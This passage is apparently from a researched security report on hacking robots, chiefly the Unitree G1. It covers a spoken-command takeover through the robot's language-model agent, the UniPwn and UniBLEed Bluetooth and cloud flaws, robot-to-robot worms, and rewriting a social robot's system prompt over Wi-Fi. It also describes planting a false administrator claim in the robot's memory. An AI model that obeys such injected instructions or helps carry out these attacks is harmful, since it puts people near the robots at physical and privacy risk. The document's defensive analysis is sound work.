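The researchers say in one place that this attack can reach any internet-connected G1, and in another that it can reach any internet-connected Unitree robot. The narrower claim is safer, because the G1 is the only model they name in connection with the cloud flaw. Even that claim must rest on how the cloud service treated robots in general, since nobody could have tested every G1.

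The combination also makes supervision ineffective, because a staff member beside the robot might overhear a suspicious request but would not see an attacker who came in through the cloud.

### The takeover in about a minute

The best first-hand press account is *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), published eleven days before the congress talk. It describes how Qu took over a Unitree humanoid for the Chinese business news service Yicai. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist.

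Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. The second step matters for safety because an operator's first reaction to a misbehaving robot may be to reach for the controller, which had stopped working in this demonstration.

The article doesn't mention a spoken command, so we can't conclude that Qu used one to gain control in a minute. Qu may have used a radio or network flaw instead. The minute also doesn't include the time spent finding the flaw and preparing the attack. DARKNAVY's other published time is an hour, which the team needed to gain control of a Lite-series robot dog from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, while testing its low-level security.

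Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, offered a reason why such attacks work. About 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and Unitree often shipped them with remote login and low-level control switched on for developers' convenience. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before selling a car. Lin was talking about robot dogs, but the G1 also sells largely to laboratories and developers.

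### The stage demonstration in Shanghai

Qu and Xu gave the public demonstration in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) gives the fullest account but does not name its sources. The researchers took full control of an internet-connected Unitree humanoid by talking to it, using a flaw in its built-in agent. In less than three minutes, that robot compromised a second one that had no internet connection. On the researchers' command, a hacked robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

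The account gives the robot's price as about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). That fits the G1, which Yicai's *Androids Dominate World Robot Conference in Beijing* lists at 99,000 yuan. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a page by the investment firm Activant Capital, identifies the robot as the G1. It also says the robot struck the mannequin "on a single spoken command", but in the fuller account, speech provided the initial access and the robot struck on a separate command after the takeover.

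Other retellings vary more. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes an Interesting Engineering article that credits Yicai with the story, but Qiao's article in Yicai mentions neither speech nor the second robot. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* is a short trade-press brief. *Hacking Embodied AI*, from the threat-intelligence vendor Recorded Future, describes the one-minute takeover alongside the stage demonstration. The table compares these accounts with the researchers' own summary of their talk.

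| Account | How the first robot came under control | Effect on other robots | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatical Futurist | Voice alone | One offline robot, in under three minutes | NFC |
| Slashdot | Spoken commands | One offline robot, within minutes | Short-range wireless |
| OODA Loop | Voice commands or wireless links | One offline robot | Short-range wireless |
| Recorded Future | Voice commands and short-range wireless attacks | Nearby robots, including some "not actively in use" | Short-range wireless |
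| Qiao | Remote takeover in about a minute | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| *Skynet Starter Kit* | One spoken or typed sentence | None mentioned | Bluetooth, LoRa and Wi-Fi, as ways to reach a robot nearby |

The phrase "not actively in use" is probably a misreading of "offline". A robot without an internet connection can still be switched on, with its radios receiving, which makes it a much easier target than one that is switched off. Activant Capital goes further and writes that the attack created a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, but the fuller account describes only two robots.

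### Was the link really NFC?

NFC, the radio technology behind contactless payment cards, works over a few centimetres, so the two machines would have had to be almost touching if the first robot had used it. The researchers do not list NFC among the channels in their talk, but they call short-range links "near-field radios" and name Bluetooth and LoRa as examples. NFC stands for near-field communication, so a reporter or translator could easily have confused the two.

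Bluetooth is a more likely link than NFC, because another group had already described UniPwn, a flaw that lets one compromised Unitree robot attack others over Bluetooth. This is an inference, since the researchers may have used a different attack on stage from those in the talk. The difference matters to anyone who runs several robots, because keeping them a metre apart would stop an attack over NFC, but Bluetooth can reach across a room.

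The stage account also suggests that the spoken attack may work only on a robot that is online. The first robot was online, while the second was offline and was compromised by radio rather than speech. DARKNAVY's researchers describe the agent as running on the robot, but Mayoral-Vilches found that the chat program on his G1 stayed connected to an outside server. Both can be true if the agent's program runs on the robot and the language model runs elsewhere. A robot without a connection would then have no model to respond to the sentence. If so, taking the robot offline would block both the spoken attack and the cloud attack, but it would also disable the conversation feature that many operators bought the robot for.

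### What the demonstrations leave open

The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, the speaking distance or the noise level. In a stage demonstration, the team chooses the robot, controls much of the sound and can rehearse. Fanatical Futurist describes "a single whispered word of command", but the researchers claim only a sentence, and neither account supports the claim that it was whispered.

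Dorzhiev's simulated robot followed a spoken order even after the speech recogniser had garbled most of the message. That result may not carry over to attacks on a robot's software, because Dorzhiev's order only had to convey a destination. A sentence that makes an agent run a particular command may depend on exact words or names, so a single misheard word could spoil it. An attacker could try again, but repeated odd requests are more likely to attract attention in a shop.

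There is no comparable evidence for other makers' humanoids. DARKNAVY's work on the Deep Robotics robot dog involved low-level flaws, not speech. Whether the spoken attack would work on a robot from AgiBot, UBTECH or Galbot depends mainly on which functions the maker gave its agent and which permissions the agent's program has. The same is true of a Unitree robot whose operator has replaced the built-in agent. An operator who adds a function for running commands could create the flaw on a robot that didn't have it.

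Later demonstrations show that speech can make other robots move, which is different from gaining access to their software. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that presenters at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 used speech to make a Unitree Go2 robot dog attack a person.

The researchers' summary also gives no firmware version, so an operator can't compare it with the version on their own robot. An update since December 2025 may have fixed the flaw, but it may also have given the agent new functions that attackers could exploit.

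### Unitree's response

Unitree doesn't appear to have named a firmware version that stops the spoken attack. It has been clearer about the LoRa radio flaw. According to heise, it told the researchers that only the next hardware generation can fix that flaw, so robots already sold will keep it. Qiao reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while the robot makers Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not yet done so.

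*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes research from August 2026 in which the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found a way to gain root access through the G1's AI chat service. The service accepted an uploaded file without properly checking where it would be stored, and another program, running as root, would then execute it. The attacker needs a network connection to the robot but doesn't use the language model, so removing dangerous functions from the agent would not have closed this flaw.

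Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that the flaw affects the G1 EDU with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 and that Laflamme reproduced his findings on four robots. Unitree paid him $1,000 for the flaw and $4,000 for a second attack that starts over Bluetooth. Unitree also fixed its cloud service, which had released a robot's key to any logged-in account without checking that the account owned the robot.

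It is unclear whether this cloud flaw, which Laflamme reported in May 2026 and Unitree fixed in July, is the one DARKNAVY used. If it is, it stayed open for about half a year after the congress talk. A fix in the cloud reaches every robot at once, but fixing the software on the robots requires an update. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) found no confirmed firmware fix by 27 August. In early September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of Laflamme's findings but had not said whether any public version contained them. Until it does, operators can't tell from a G1's version number whether the chat service is safe.

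## What can someone do from a few metres away or on the same network?

Security researchers have gained root access to Unitree humanoids over Bluetooth from nearby, and also over a network connection. Using a second computer on the same Wi-Fi, they replaced the system prompt of a small social robot from another maker. In each case the attacker sends data to an ordinary program, so the attack doesn't pass through a language model that could refuse it. Makers have fixed some of these flaws, but outsiders have confirmed few of the fixes.

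### Why a set-up link has to listen to strangers

A robot usually has no keyboard for entering a network name and password. Many makers therefore use Bluetooth provisioning, in which a phone app sends these settings to the robot, over Bluetooth Low Energy, a form of Bluetooth for short messages.

During first setup, the robot has no record of an owner, so it must accept messages from an unfamiliar phone. Over the radio, a stranger's phone looks just like the buyer's. The robot can tell them apart only if the buyer has something the stranger lacks, such as a code printed inside the box or access to a button on the robot that opens the link for a minute. A stranger across the room can't read the code or press the button. A secret stored in the app is much weaker because anyone can download the app and extract it.

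The robot needs new Wi-Fi settings whenever it moves to another building, so a maker has a reason to leave the program that receives them over this link running after the first day. The program needs high privileges to change the robot's network configuration. On Unitree's robots it ran as root, so a mistake in it could give a stranger access to far more than the Wi-Fi settings.

### UniPwn: one key for every robot

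UniPwn is a set of flaws in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree's robots. Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found the flaws and published them on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called UniPwn the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as its editors knew. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous, explains how the flaws combine.

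The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but every robot used the same key. Makris had posted the keys on X in July, so anyone could then write messages that any affected robot would decrypt. The robot's only check on the sender was whether the encrypted message contained one fixed word, which was the same on every robot. AHA! concludes that there was no real authentication beyond knowing the shared key.

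The last flaw let anyone with access to the settings take control of the robot. Unitree's program passed the network name and password to a script that ran as root, without removing characters that the operating system treats as part of a command. An attacker could therefore enter a command in place of the network name, and the robot would run it. Security engineers call this command injection. As in prompt injection, a program treats data as instructions, but command injection has a complete and long-known fix, which is to pass the text on in a form that the operating system can't execute.

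#### Why the severity scores understate it

The public CVE catalogue splits UniPwn into four entries. Two cover the command injection, which affects two separate scripts, one covers the shared key, and one covers the weak identity check. Each entry can carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS, and the split makes the whole look milder than it is. The base score in version 3.1 of the standard, for a flaw whose effects stay within one system, is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal:

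impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four factors describe how the attacker reaches the system, how complicated the attack is, which privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. Conditions that make the attack easier get higher values.

AHA! scored the injection flaw at 7.3, assuming the attacker already has low-level privileges, like a logged-in user. It calls this assumption somewhat misleading, because the shared key lets anyone act as a logged-in user. If the attacker needs no privileges, the privileges value (PR) in the scoring formula rises from 0.62 to 0.85 and the score becomes 8.1. *CVE-2025-60250* (2025), the entry for the shared key in the catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, gives that flaw only 4.7. An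 operator who repairs the highest-scoring flaws first would therefore leave the key flaw until last, although AHA! writes that repairing it properly would have blocked this route.

#### Which robots it affected

AHA! states that the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs were all exposed when running the firmware current in September 2025. It lists tested versions for only the Go2 (1.0.19 to 1.1.8) and the G1 (up to 1.4.4). The evidence for the H1 and B2 is shared software. According to NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, all Unitree models run firmware from one code base, with a humanoid branch and a four-legged branch. That makes it likely that the H1 and B2 were exposed too, though it is weaker evidence than testing them.

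The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could go much further, for example by hiding a program in the start-up routine that sends out data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. Root access does allow this. He was also concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. The researchers tried to warn the police before publication but got no answer.

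#### Four months of disclosure, and the state of the fix

The researchers first wrote to Unitree on 14 May 2025, by email and through a public page for one of its software projects. On 20 July, according to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree indicated that a fix might take years. It stopped answering that month, and the researchers published two months later. On 29 September, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

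AHA!'s timeline ends there. According to *CVE-2025-60017*, an undated page by the security company SentinelOne about one of the two injection entries, the US database listed no advisory from Unitree and no fixed version. Nobody appears to have published a test of the original attack on later firmware.

Unitree probably replaced the shared key on the G1 around firmware 1.4.5, the next number after the last one in AHA!'s list. The evidence is indirect. In 2026, Olivier Laflamme attacked G1 robots on firmware 1.4.5 and later, and he had to get a key specific to the individual robot through Unitree's cloud service. He wouldn't have needed it if the shared key had still opened the link. This evidence doesn't cover the H1, the Go2 or the B2, and operators of those robots have no published version number to rely on.

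### UniBLEed: a separate key, and a cloud service that gave it away

Laflamme's UniBLEed, published on 27 August 2026, describes two attacks on the G1 EDU. Each gives the attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's motors, camera and loudspeaker.

#### Over the network

The attack over the network uses the flaw in the AI chat service's file uploads. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists two further weaknesses that the attack needs. The bridge program that carries the phone app's messages into the middleware didn't check who sent them, and the robot stored a fixed encryption key where any program on board could read it. Because of these weaknesses, the attacker needs no password. The entry scores 8.8 on the scale used for UniPwn.

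Laskov (2026) writes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that the G1 also works as a router, so an attacker can connect by Ethernet cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point. Keeping the robot off the building's network would not remove either route.

#### Over Bluetooth

The Bluetooth attack starts with a stranger near the robot. In outline, it went as follows:

1. The attacker's device asked the robot for its key. The robot answered without pairing, but the key was in an encrypted form that only Unitree's cloud service could open.
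2. The attacker passed the encrypted key to the cloud service from an ordinary Unitree account. The service returned the readable key without checking that the account owned this robot.
3. With the key, the attacker passed the robot's Bluetooth check and gained the right to change its Wi-Fi settings.
4. The attacker made the robot join a hotspot that they controlled.
5. A memory error in the robot's Bluetooth program then gave the attacker root access.

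Unitree's design was sound up to the second step. A stranger could collect the encrypted key but not read it, and the cloud could control who could read it. Paganini quotes Laflamme as saying that the same key also gave access to the signalling for the live video and data link, so the mistake in the cloud exposed the phone app's connection as well.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a related mistake in Shark robot vacuums. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate for the company's cloud, with permissions so broad that someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same region. The researcher who found this controlled a second vacuum that he had also bought. SharkNinja fixed the problem on the cloud side in July 2026.

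INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes UniBLEed's Bluetooth attack as needing no pairing or credentials. The robot itself required neither, but Laflamme's route also needed a Unitree account, which anyone could open for free. The title of his write-up refers to any Unitree G1 within Bluetooth range, while the catalogue entries cover the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws on other models. Хакер adds that the affected robots have hardware revision V1.0.

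Laflamme also used the network flaw to get information he needed for the last Bluetooth step. Fixing only the chat service might therefore have stopped the attack he demonstrated, but it would have left the memory error in place for anyone who could get that information another way.

#### What is fixed, and who has checked

Unitree handled this report very differently from the one in 2025. It repaired the cloud service before Laflamme published, and Paganini writes that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal.

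Since the cloud fix, an attacker needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. An earlier version of The Hacker News's report said that owners could still recover their own robot's key. The risk is small for a laboratory that has always kept its G1 to itself. It is larger for a rented or second-hand robot, because an earlier user who had linked it to their own account might still have the key and could come back within radio range. That depends on whether the key changes when the robot gets a new owner, which is unclear from the published accounts.

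Fixing the flaws on the robot itself requires new firmware. According to a 4 December 2026 article in Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack. The article attributes this claim to Laflamme, who has not checked the fix himself. It also treats UniBLEed as a single attack with two catalogue numbers, so it is unclear whether the new version blocks the network route too. No independent test of 1.5.5.0 seems to be public. Version 1.5.2 is known to be vulnerable, so operators have reason to install the newer one, but the evidence does not support the article's conclusion that the problem is "largely" fixed.

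### Can one robot infect the next?

A worm could in principle spread through either set of Bluetooth flaws, because a compromised robot has the same kind of radio as the attacker's laptop. *CVE-2025-60251* (2025), an entry published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked one of the UniPwn flaws as not automatable. But that rating covers only the weak identity check, which doesn't by itself let anyone run a command. A worm would combine it with the shared key and the command injection.

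Laflamme tried automatic spread on two G1 robots in one room, and it worked. DARKNAVY's stage demonstration in Shanghai also involved one robot compromising another. These tests show that a jump is possible, and they leave open how far an outbreak would go. A worm keeps growing only if each compromised robot compromises more than one other on average, which can be written roughly as:

R = n × q

Here n is the number of vulnerable, uncompromised robots that come within range of a compromised one, and q is the share of them on which the attack works. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. A test with two robots shows that q can be above zero, but n depends on where the robots are. In a shop with a single G1, n is zero on most days. A school, rental depot or trade fair might have dozens of robots within range of one another, and updating the firmware on half of them would halve n.

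The number of robots a worm can reach is hard to estimate because robots can walk, whereas a worm on a smart lamp can reach only the lamps nearby. AHA! describes an attacker who takes control of one robot and steers it towards others, which the worm then compromises as they come into range.

The UniPwn worm could spread without internet access because the robots shared a key. The UniBLEed worm needed a new key for each robot, and Laflamme's version got those keys from Unitree's cloud. According to The Hacker News, Laflamme said that the ownership check broke that version. An attacker could still adapt it for robots whose keys they already had. This would be more useful to someone who had collected the keys of a whole rental fleet than to a stranger at a fair.

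### Replacing a robot's instructions over Wi-Fi

An attacker on the same network may not need root access to change how a robot treats people. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, changed the system prompt of a Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot from Pollen Robotics. It isn't a humanoid in the sense that the G1 is. It has a camera, microphones, a loudspeaker and a motorised head, and it connects by USB to a computer that runs its conversation program. The language model runs in the cloud.

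#### The missing check

The conversation program lets the owner choose a "personality", a stored profile whose main part is the system prompt. The owner edits it on a web page served by the computer next to the robot. Akingbola and colleagues found that starting the program with this page switched on made it accept connections from any device that could reach the computer. The page had no login, so anyone with such a device could save a new personality with one request and activate it with another.

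The tool Pollen used to build the web page accepts only local connections by default, and another service in the same software did too. Akingbola and colleagues therefore read the open setting as an isolated oversight.

Researchers attacked a real robot in July 2026, once from the computer running its software and once from another device on the Wi-Fi. Each attack took less than two seconds and changed the robot's personality, so that it answered in French in one case and in Spanish in the other. In the test from the same computer, the new personality survived a restart of the program, so it would have stayed until somebody noticed and changed it back. A customer who hears a robot guide speak the wrong language will probably tell the staff, but an instruction to recommend a particular product or ask visitors for their phone numbers would be much harder to notice.

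#### What the attack shows about refusals

The researchers also tried to change the robot's behaviour by giving it text as a user would. They wrote eleven prompts by hand, in five categories, and by their count none succeeded. They call this a limited check, because an automated search might have found wording that worked. In this attack, the attacker had written the system prompt, so a model that resists visitors' attempts to override that prompt is protecting the attacker's instructions.

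A plan checker has the same problem if it reads the system prompt to learn what the robot may do, because it will treat the attacker's text as the operator's rules. A checker with its own fixed limits would not have this weakness.

The experiment doesn't show how far a hostile system prompt could go. The model's training still applies after the change, and the most harmful effect Akingbola and colleagues demonstrated was a change of language. They suggest that an attacker could spy on a care home through the camera and microphones, or have the robot persuade a resident to do something, but they tested neither. The robot they used can do little physical damage. The same mistake would be more dangerous on a humanoid with arms and an agent that can call functions to move them.

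One of the eleven prompts asked the robot to remember a false claim that the speaker had administrator authority. It was counted among the failures, but the model stored the claim in its long-term memory. Nothing improper followed in that session, but later sessions could read the note. The memory tool's instructions told the model not to store sensitive data, but no code enforced this. When the researchers called the storage function directly, without the model, it accepted a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a health diagnosis and part of a payment-card number.

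#### The score, and an attack through a web page

Akingbola and colleagues scored the missing login at 6.5, or medium severity. The score includes a full loss of integrity, because the attacker can rewrite all of the robot's instructions, but no loss of confidentiality or availability. The formula has no term for the people in the room, so the same flaw would get the same score in a website chatbot as in a robot beside a patient's bed.

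The researchers found a second attack that doesn't require the attacker to be on the robot's network. If someone on that network opens a malicious web page, the page can make their browser save a new personality on the robot's computer. The page can't activate the personality, because browsers block that type of request between unrelated sites. Someone would have to activate it later, and the researchers saw no evidence that this happens in normal use.

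This flaw also scores 6.5. AV rises from 0.62 to 0.85 because the attack can come from anywhere on the internet, but UI falls from 0.85 to 0.62 because a person has to open the page, so their product stays the same.

#### How common the mistake is

The attack fails on networks that block wireless devices from communicating with one another. Many guest networks and most company networks do this, but the home router in the experiment did not. A robot on a museum's well-run guest Wi-Fi may therefore be safer from this attack than one on a home network.

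The team then looked for the same mistake in other projects. Their search returned 59 public software repositories, of which 12 were real applications for robots or similar agents. They could read the source code of 11. In 10 of these, anyone who could reach the program could change something without logging in, and the remaining one was open because of its framework's default setting. One program let strangers shut down a receptionist robot. Students and hobbyists wrote these projects, so the result shows how easily developers make the mistake, but not how many commercial robots have it.

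Akingbola and colleagues reported the flaw privately to Pollen Robotics before publishing, but they do not name a repaired version. They tested one robot with one version of the program on Windows, and did not test the full Reachy Mini, which has an onboard computer.

### An open control page on a robot dog

The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. The most direct is another missing login, which meant that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its commands, including the emergency stop. Someone with a modified copy of the app could also join a session without the operator noticing, and an attacker on the network could disconnect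 the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

When INCIBE published the advisory in July 2026, no solution had been reported. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an earlier advisory with the same title, lists three other flaws in version 0.27.2 and also reports no solution. INCIBE rated one of the flaws critical because an attacker could imitate the control tablet and take full control of the robot, which accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network.

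### How access, skill and control compare

The table compares the attacks. "Effort" means what a person needs to carry one out once the research is public. It excludes finding the flaws, which takes much longer.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Effort | Depth of control | After a restart | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn on the G1, H1, Go2 and B2 | Bluetooth range | Low; keys and sample code are public | Root access | Root access allows lasting changes; the published sample only restarts the robot | Probably repaired on newer G1 firmware; otherwise unconfirmed |
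| UniBLEed over the network, G1 EDU | Cable or Wi-Fi connection to the robot | Moderate | Root access | Root access allows lasting changes | Unclear |
| UniBLEed over Bluetooth, G1 EDU | Bluetooth range, with the robot's key | High | Root access | Root access allows lasting changes | Cloud repaired; firmware fix reported but unchecked |
| Personality change, Reachy Mini Lite | Same Wi-Fi | Low; two web requests | System prompt | Change remained in the local test | No repaired version named |
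| Open control page, Vision 60 | Robot's internal Wi-Fi | Low | Movement, cameras, emergency stop | INCIBE describes no lasting change | No solution reported |

An attack that takes more skill doesn't necessarily give deeper access. UniPwn gave root access with little effort, while the equally easy personality change reached only the settings. Laflamme needed about three months to build his attacks, though Paganini stresses that none of it required exotic methods. Laflamme relied on a decompiled phone app, a firmware encryption scheme that other researchers had broken years before, and a kind of memory error much older than humanoid robots. A stranger with his code could skip most of that work but, now that the cloud has been repaired, would still need the right key.

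Whether a passer-by can tamper with a robot therefore often depends on what they know rather than how close they are. In September 2025, anyone who had read Makris's post had the key to every affected Unitree robot. A year later, the routes known so far let a stranger tamper with a G1 running current firmware only if they have dealt with that particular robot before.

Control without root access can still be dangerous while it lasts. Someone who steers a Vision 60 through its open page can walk it into a person, and the operator may be unable to regain control. With root access, an attacker can also remove the protections that make a robot safe enough to use near people. Laflamme mentions altering the software that interprets what the robot sees and disabling collision detection on a machine of about 90 pounds (some 40 kilograms). He adds that someone could steal the robot by walking it off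 the premises.

New firmware closes the way in, but it doesn't necessarily remove a program that an intruder installed earlier. Makris's example was a hidden program that blocks updates. If a robot was exposed for months and then fails to install version 1.5.5.0, the cause may be an ordinary fault or such a program, and the robot's own status display is no longer a reliable way to tell which.

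## What can someone do with their hands on the robot?

A stranger can make a Unitree G1 fall over within seconds by switching off or pulling out its battery. Changing its software by touch takes longer and usually requires a laptop, knowledge of the model and time alone with the robot. Two studies from September 2025 found debug connectors behind the G1's chest cover, but neither demonstrated an attack through them. The clearest demonstration of tampering through ordinary controls involved a robot dog, the Unitree Go2, which ran altered programs when someone pressed a key on its controller.

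The table lists ways to tamper with a G1 by hand. The times are estimates based on the steps involved, because nobody appears to have timed strangers doing this.

| What the person uses | Time | Skill | Result | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power button or battery | Seconds | None | Robot loses power and falls if standing | Normal, unless the fall broke something |
| Operator's controller | Seconds | Little | Steering, gestures, stopping | Normal |
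| Operator's phone, to pair another controller | Minutes | Little | Steering from a distance | Pairing remains |
| Network socket (G1 EDU) | Minutes | Moderate | Login to the development computer, if its password is unchanged | Changed files remain |
| USB socket | Minutes | Moderate to high | No published test | Unknown |
| Debug connectors | Probably hours | High | Possibly reading or replacing firmware; not demonstrated | Changes would remain |
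| Storage | Minutes for a removable drive, hours for a soldered chip | Moderate to high | Copied or altered files | Changes would remain |
| The whole robot | Minutes to remove | Little, but two people help | Unlimited time for everything above | Depends on what follows |

### Buttons, battery and controller

The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, Unitree's German distributor, describes an emergency stop triggered by a key combination on the handheld controller. The motors stop driving the joints but still resist movement, so the robot sinks slowly to the ground. The manual gives different combinations for firmware versions 1.0.2 and 1.0.4, so staff who learned the older one could press the wrong keys in an emergency.

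Someone without the controller can switch the robot off by holding the power button, which is on the battery in its side, for more than two seconds. MYBOTSHOP advises owners to seat the robot or hang it from a frame before shutting it down, because a standing G1 loses its balance when the motors stop. Pulling out the quick-release battery would have the same effect. The robot weighs about 35 kilograms and stands 1.27 metres tall, so it could injure a child as it falls.

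Pranksters can press a robot's emergency stop button as easily as anyone else. Pepper, an older wheeled humanoid, has one at the back of its neck, where any visitor can reach it. An unwanted stop is a minor problem if the robot stays upright. It is more disruptive on a G1, which takes about a minute to start and then needs someone to help it stand or keep people clear while it gets up by itself.

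The battery button may also be the best remaining way to stop the robot after a software takeover. In the demonstration Qiao described, the robot no longer responded to its controller. The button probably cuts the power without involving the robot's main computer, though a person would have to come within reach of the robot's arms to press it.

The controller can steer the robot, start gestures such as a handshake, and switch off all motor force, which would make a standing robot collapse. Its range is more than 100 metres in the open. Someone who picks it up while it is connected can move the robot just as the operator can. A person can also pair a different controller by entering its code in the phone app, after which it connects to the robot automatically. A visitor with the operator's unlocked phone could do this in a few minutes, though the operator would probably notice when their own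 controller stopped working.

### The sockets at the back of the neck

The G1 has a row of ten connectors at the back of its neck, with two network sockets, four USB-C sockets and four power outputs. They let developers attach sensors and computers without opening the robot.

A laptop plugged into the G1 EDU's network socket can reach both of the robot's computers, and the development computer accepts a default password that MYBOTSHOP prints in its manual. In *Current State*, a set of undated notes, a G1 user reports that this login worked over a cable and that the laptop could detect 85 data streams from the motion computer. Detecting streams is easier than controlling the robot, which the notes still list as a goal.

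Someone who logs in can change the programs on the development computer, and the changes survive a restart. If the operator runs its own conversation agent there, the intruder could rewrite the system prompt or copy the agent's passwords for online services. On some robots, MYBOTSHOP also installs a web page for steering the robot and viewing the development computer's screen, and its manual prints that page's login too. The basic G1 has no development computer, so these routes don't apply to it.

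The USB sockets could in principle accept a device that imitates a keyboard and types commands, a common attack on office computers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a G1. The attack would be easier at night, when the robot hangs in its frame, than during opening hours, when a cable hanging from its neck would attract attention.

### Behind the chest cover

The 2025 teardown by Mayoral-Vilches has a shorter companion, which he wrote with two of the people behind UniPwn. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, list three kinds of service interface inside the G1:

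- exposed plug connectors for debugging;
- empty solder pads for JTAG, a standard that lets engineers pause a processor and read its memory;
- a serial interface, which on many devices shows start-up messages and sometimes offers a login.

Engineers use such interfaces to test boards in the factory, and many makers disable them before sale. The two studies show that the connections exist, but not that they give access to anything. Mayoral-Vilches also found no tamper-evident packaging on several important chips, and no separate security chip to guard the robot's keys. He infers that an attacker could extract firmware, attach a hidden device to one of the plugs, or make the processor skip a check by disturbing its power supply. He didn't carry out any of these attacks.

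The G1's main storage is a chip on the circuit board, so a thief would have to read it through a service interface or remove it with soldering equipment. The development computer's two terabytes of storage are probably on a replaceable drive, because Nvidia sells that computer module without built-in storage. Someone with a screwdriver and some time could copy such a drive, and unless the owner has encrypted it, the copy may include recordings of visitors.

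Mayoral-Vilches withheld the method he used to get into his robot. The companion study describes a way in through the Bluetooth flaw but no hardware attack. When the studies appeared, the known methods therefore made it easier for a stranger to get root access with a phone-sized radio than for someone who had opened the robot's chest and had a soldering iron.

### What the encryption protected

Once inside, the researchers could copy the robot's files and examine its programs. The supervising program reads configuration files that determine which services start and in what order. These files were harder to examine because Unitree encrypts them in its own two-layer format, called FMX. An intruder who could rewrite them could add a service that starts with the robot.

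The inner layer combines each byte of the file with a stream of numbers that looks random:

X₍ₙ₊₁₎ = (A × Xₙ + C) mod 2³²

cᵢ = pᵢ ⊕ Kᵢ ⊕ f(i)

pᵢ is a byte of the original file and cᵢ is its encrypted form. Kᵢ is the highest byte of the current X, and ⊕ is a reversible way of combining bits. A and C are fixed numbers. The starting value X₀ comes from the robot's hardware identifiers, so two robots should encrypt the same file differently. The function f is a further step that the researchers couldn't work out.

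The outer layer uses Blowfish, an established cipher, but in a mode that encrypts identical eight-byte blocks identically, so patterns in the data remain visible. Every G1 used the same key for this layer, so finding it once opened the layer on all of them. The main report describes a search that found the key in under 0.02 seconds, while the companion attributes its recovery to names left in the supervising program.

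More than 500 attempts failed to break the inner layer, which Mayoral-Vilches takes as evidence that tying the encryption to the hardware works. But according to the companion study, X₀ has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search, though the researchers didn't fully explore this. Their main obstacle was not knowing the whole method, and that protection would disappear if somebody worked it out and published it.

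Two other defences worked. The supervising program attaches to itself as a debugger, and because Linux allows only one debugger per program, the researchers couldn't attach theirs. The robot generates new passwords each time it starts, while the development computer has a published default password.

Mayoral-Vilches grades the G1's security B+ overall and rates it above the industry average. His comparison table lists the robot as having no secrets built into its software, but the shared key he found contradicts this. He also found the private key that identifies the robot to Unitree's servers in a file that any program on the robot could read. He suggests that an intruder might be able to use this key to connect to those servers as the robot, but for ethical reasons he did not test this. If he is right, someone who copied the file could use the key without keeping the robot.

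### Firmware that anyone can repack

Encrypting a firmware package hides its contents, while signing it shows who made it. The manufacturer signs with a secret key that never leaves the company, and the robot needs only the matching public key to check the signature.

Unitree encrypted its firmware packages but didn't sign them, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory based on work by Andreas Makris. The robot contains everything needed to decrypt a package, and the same information is enough to encrypt a new one, so the robot can't distinguish Unitree's firmware from anyone else's. AHA! believes this affected all of Unitree's current models in February 2026.

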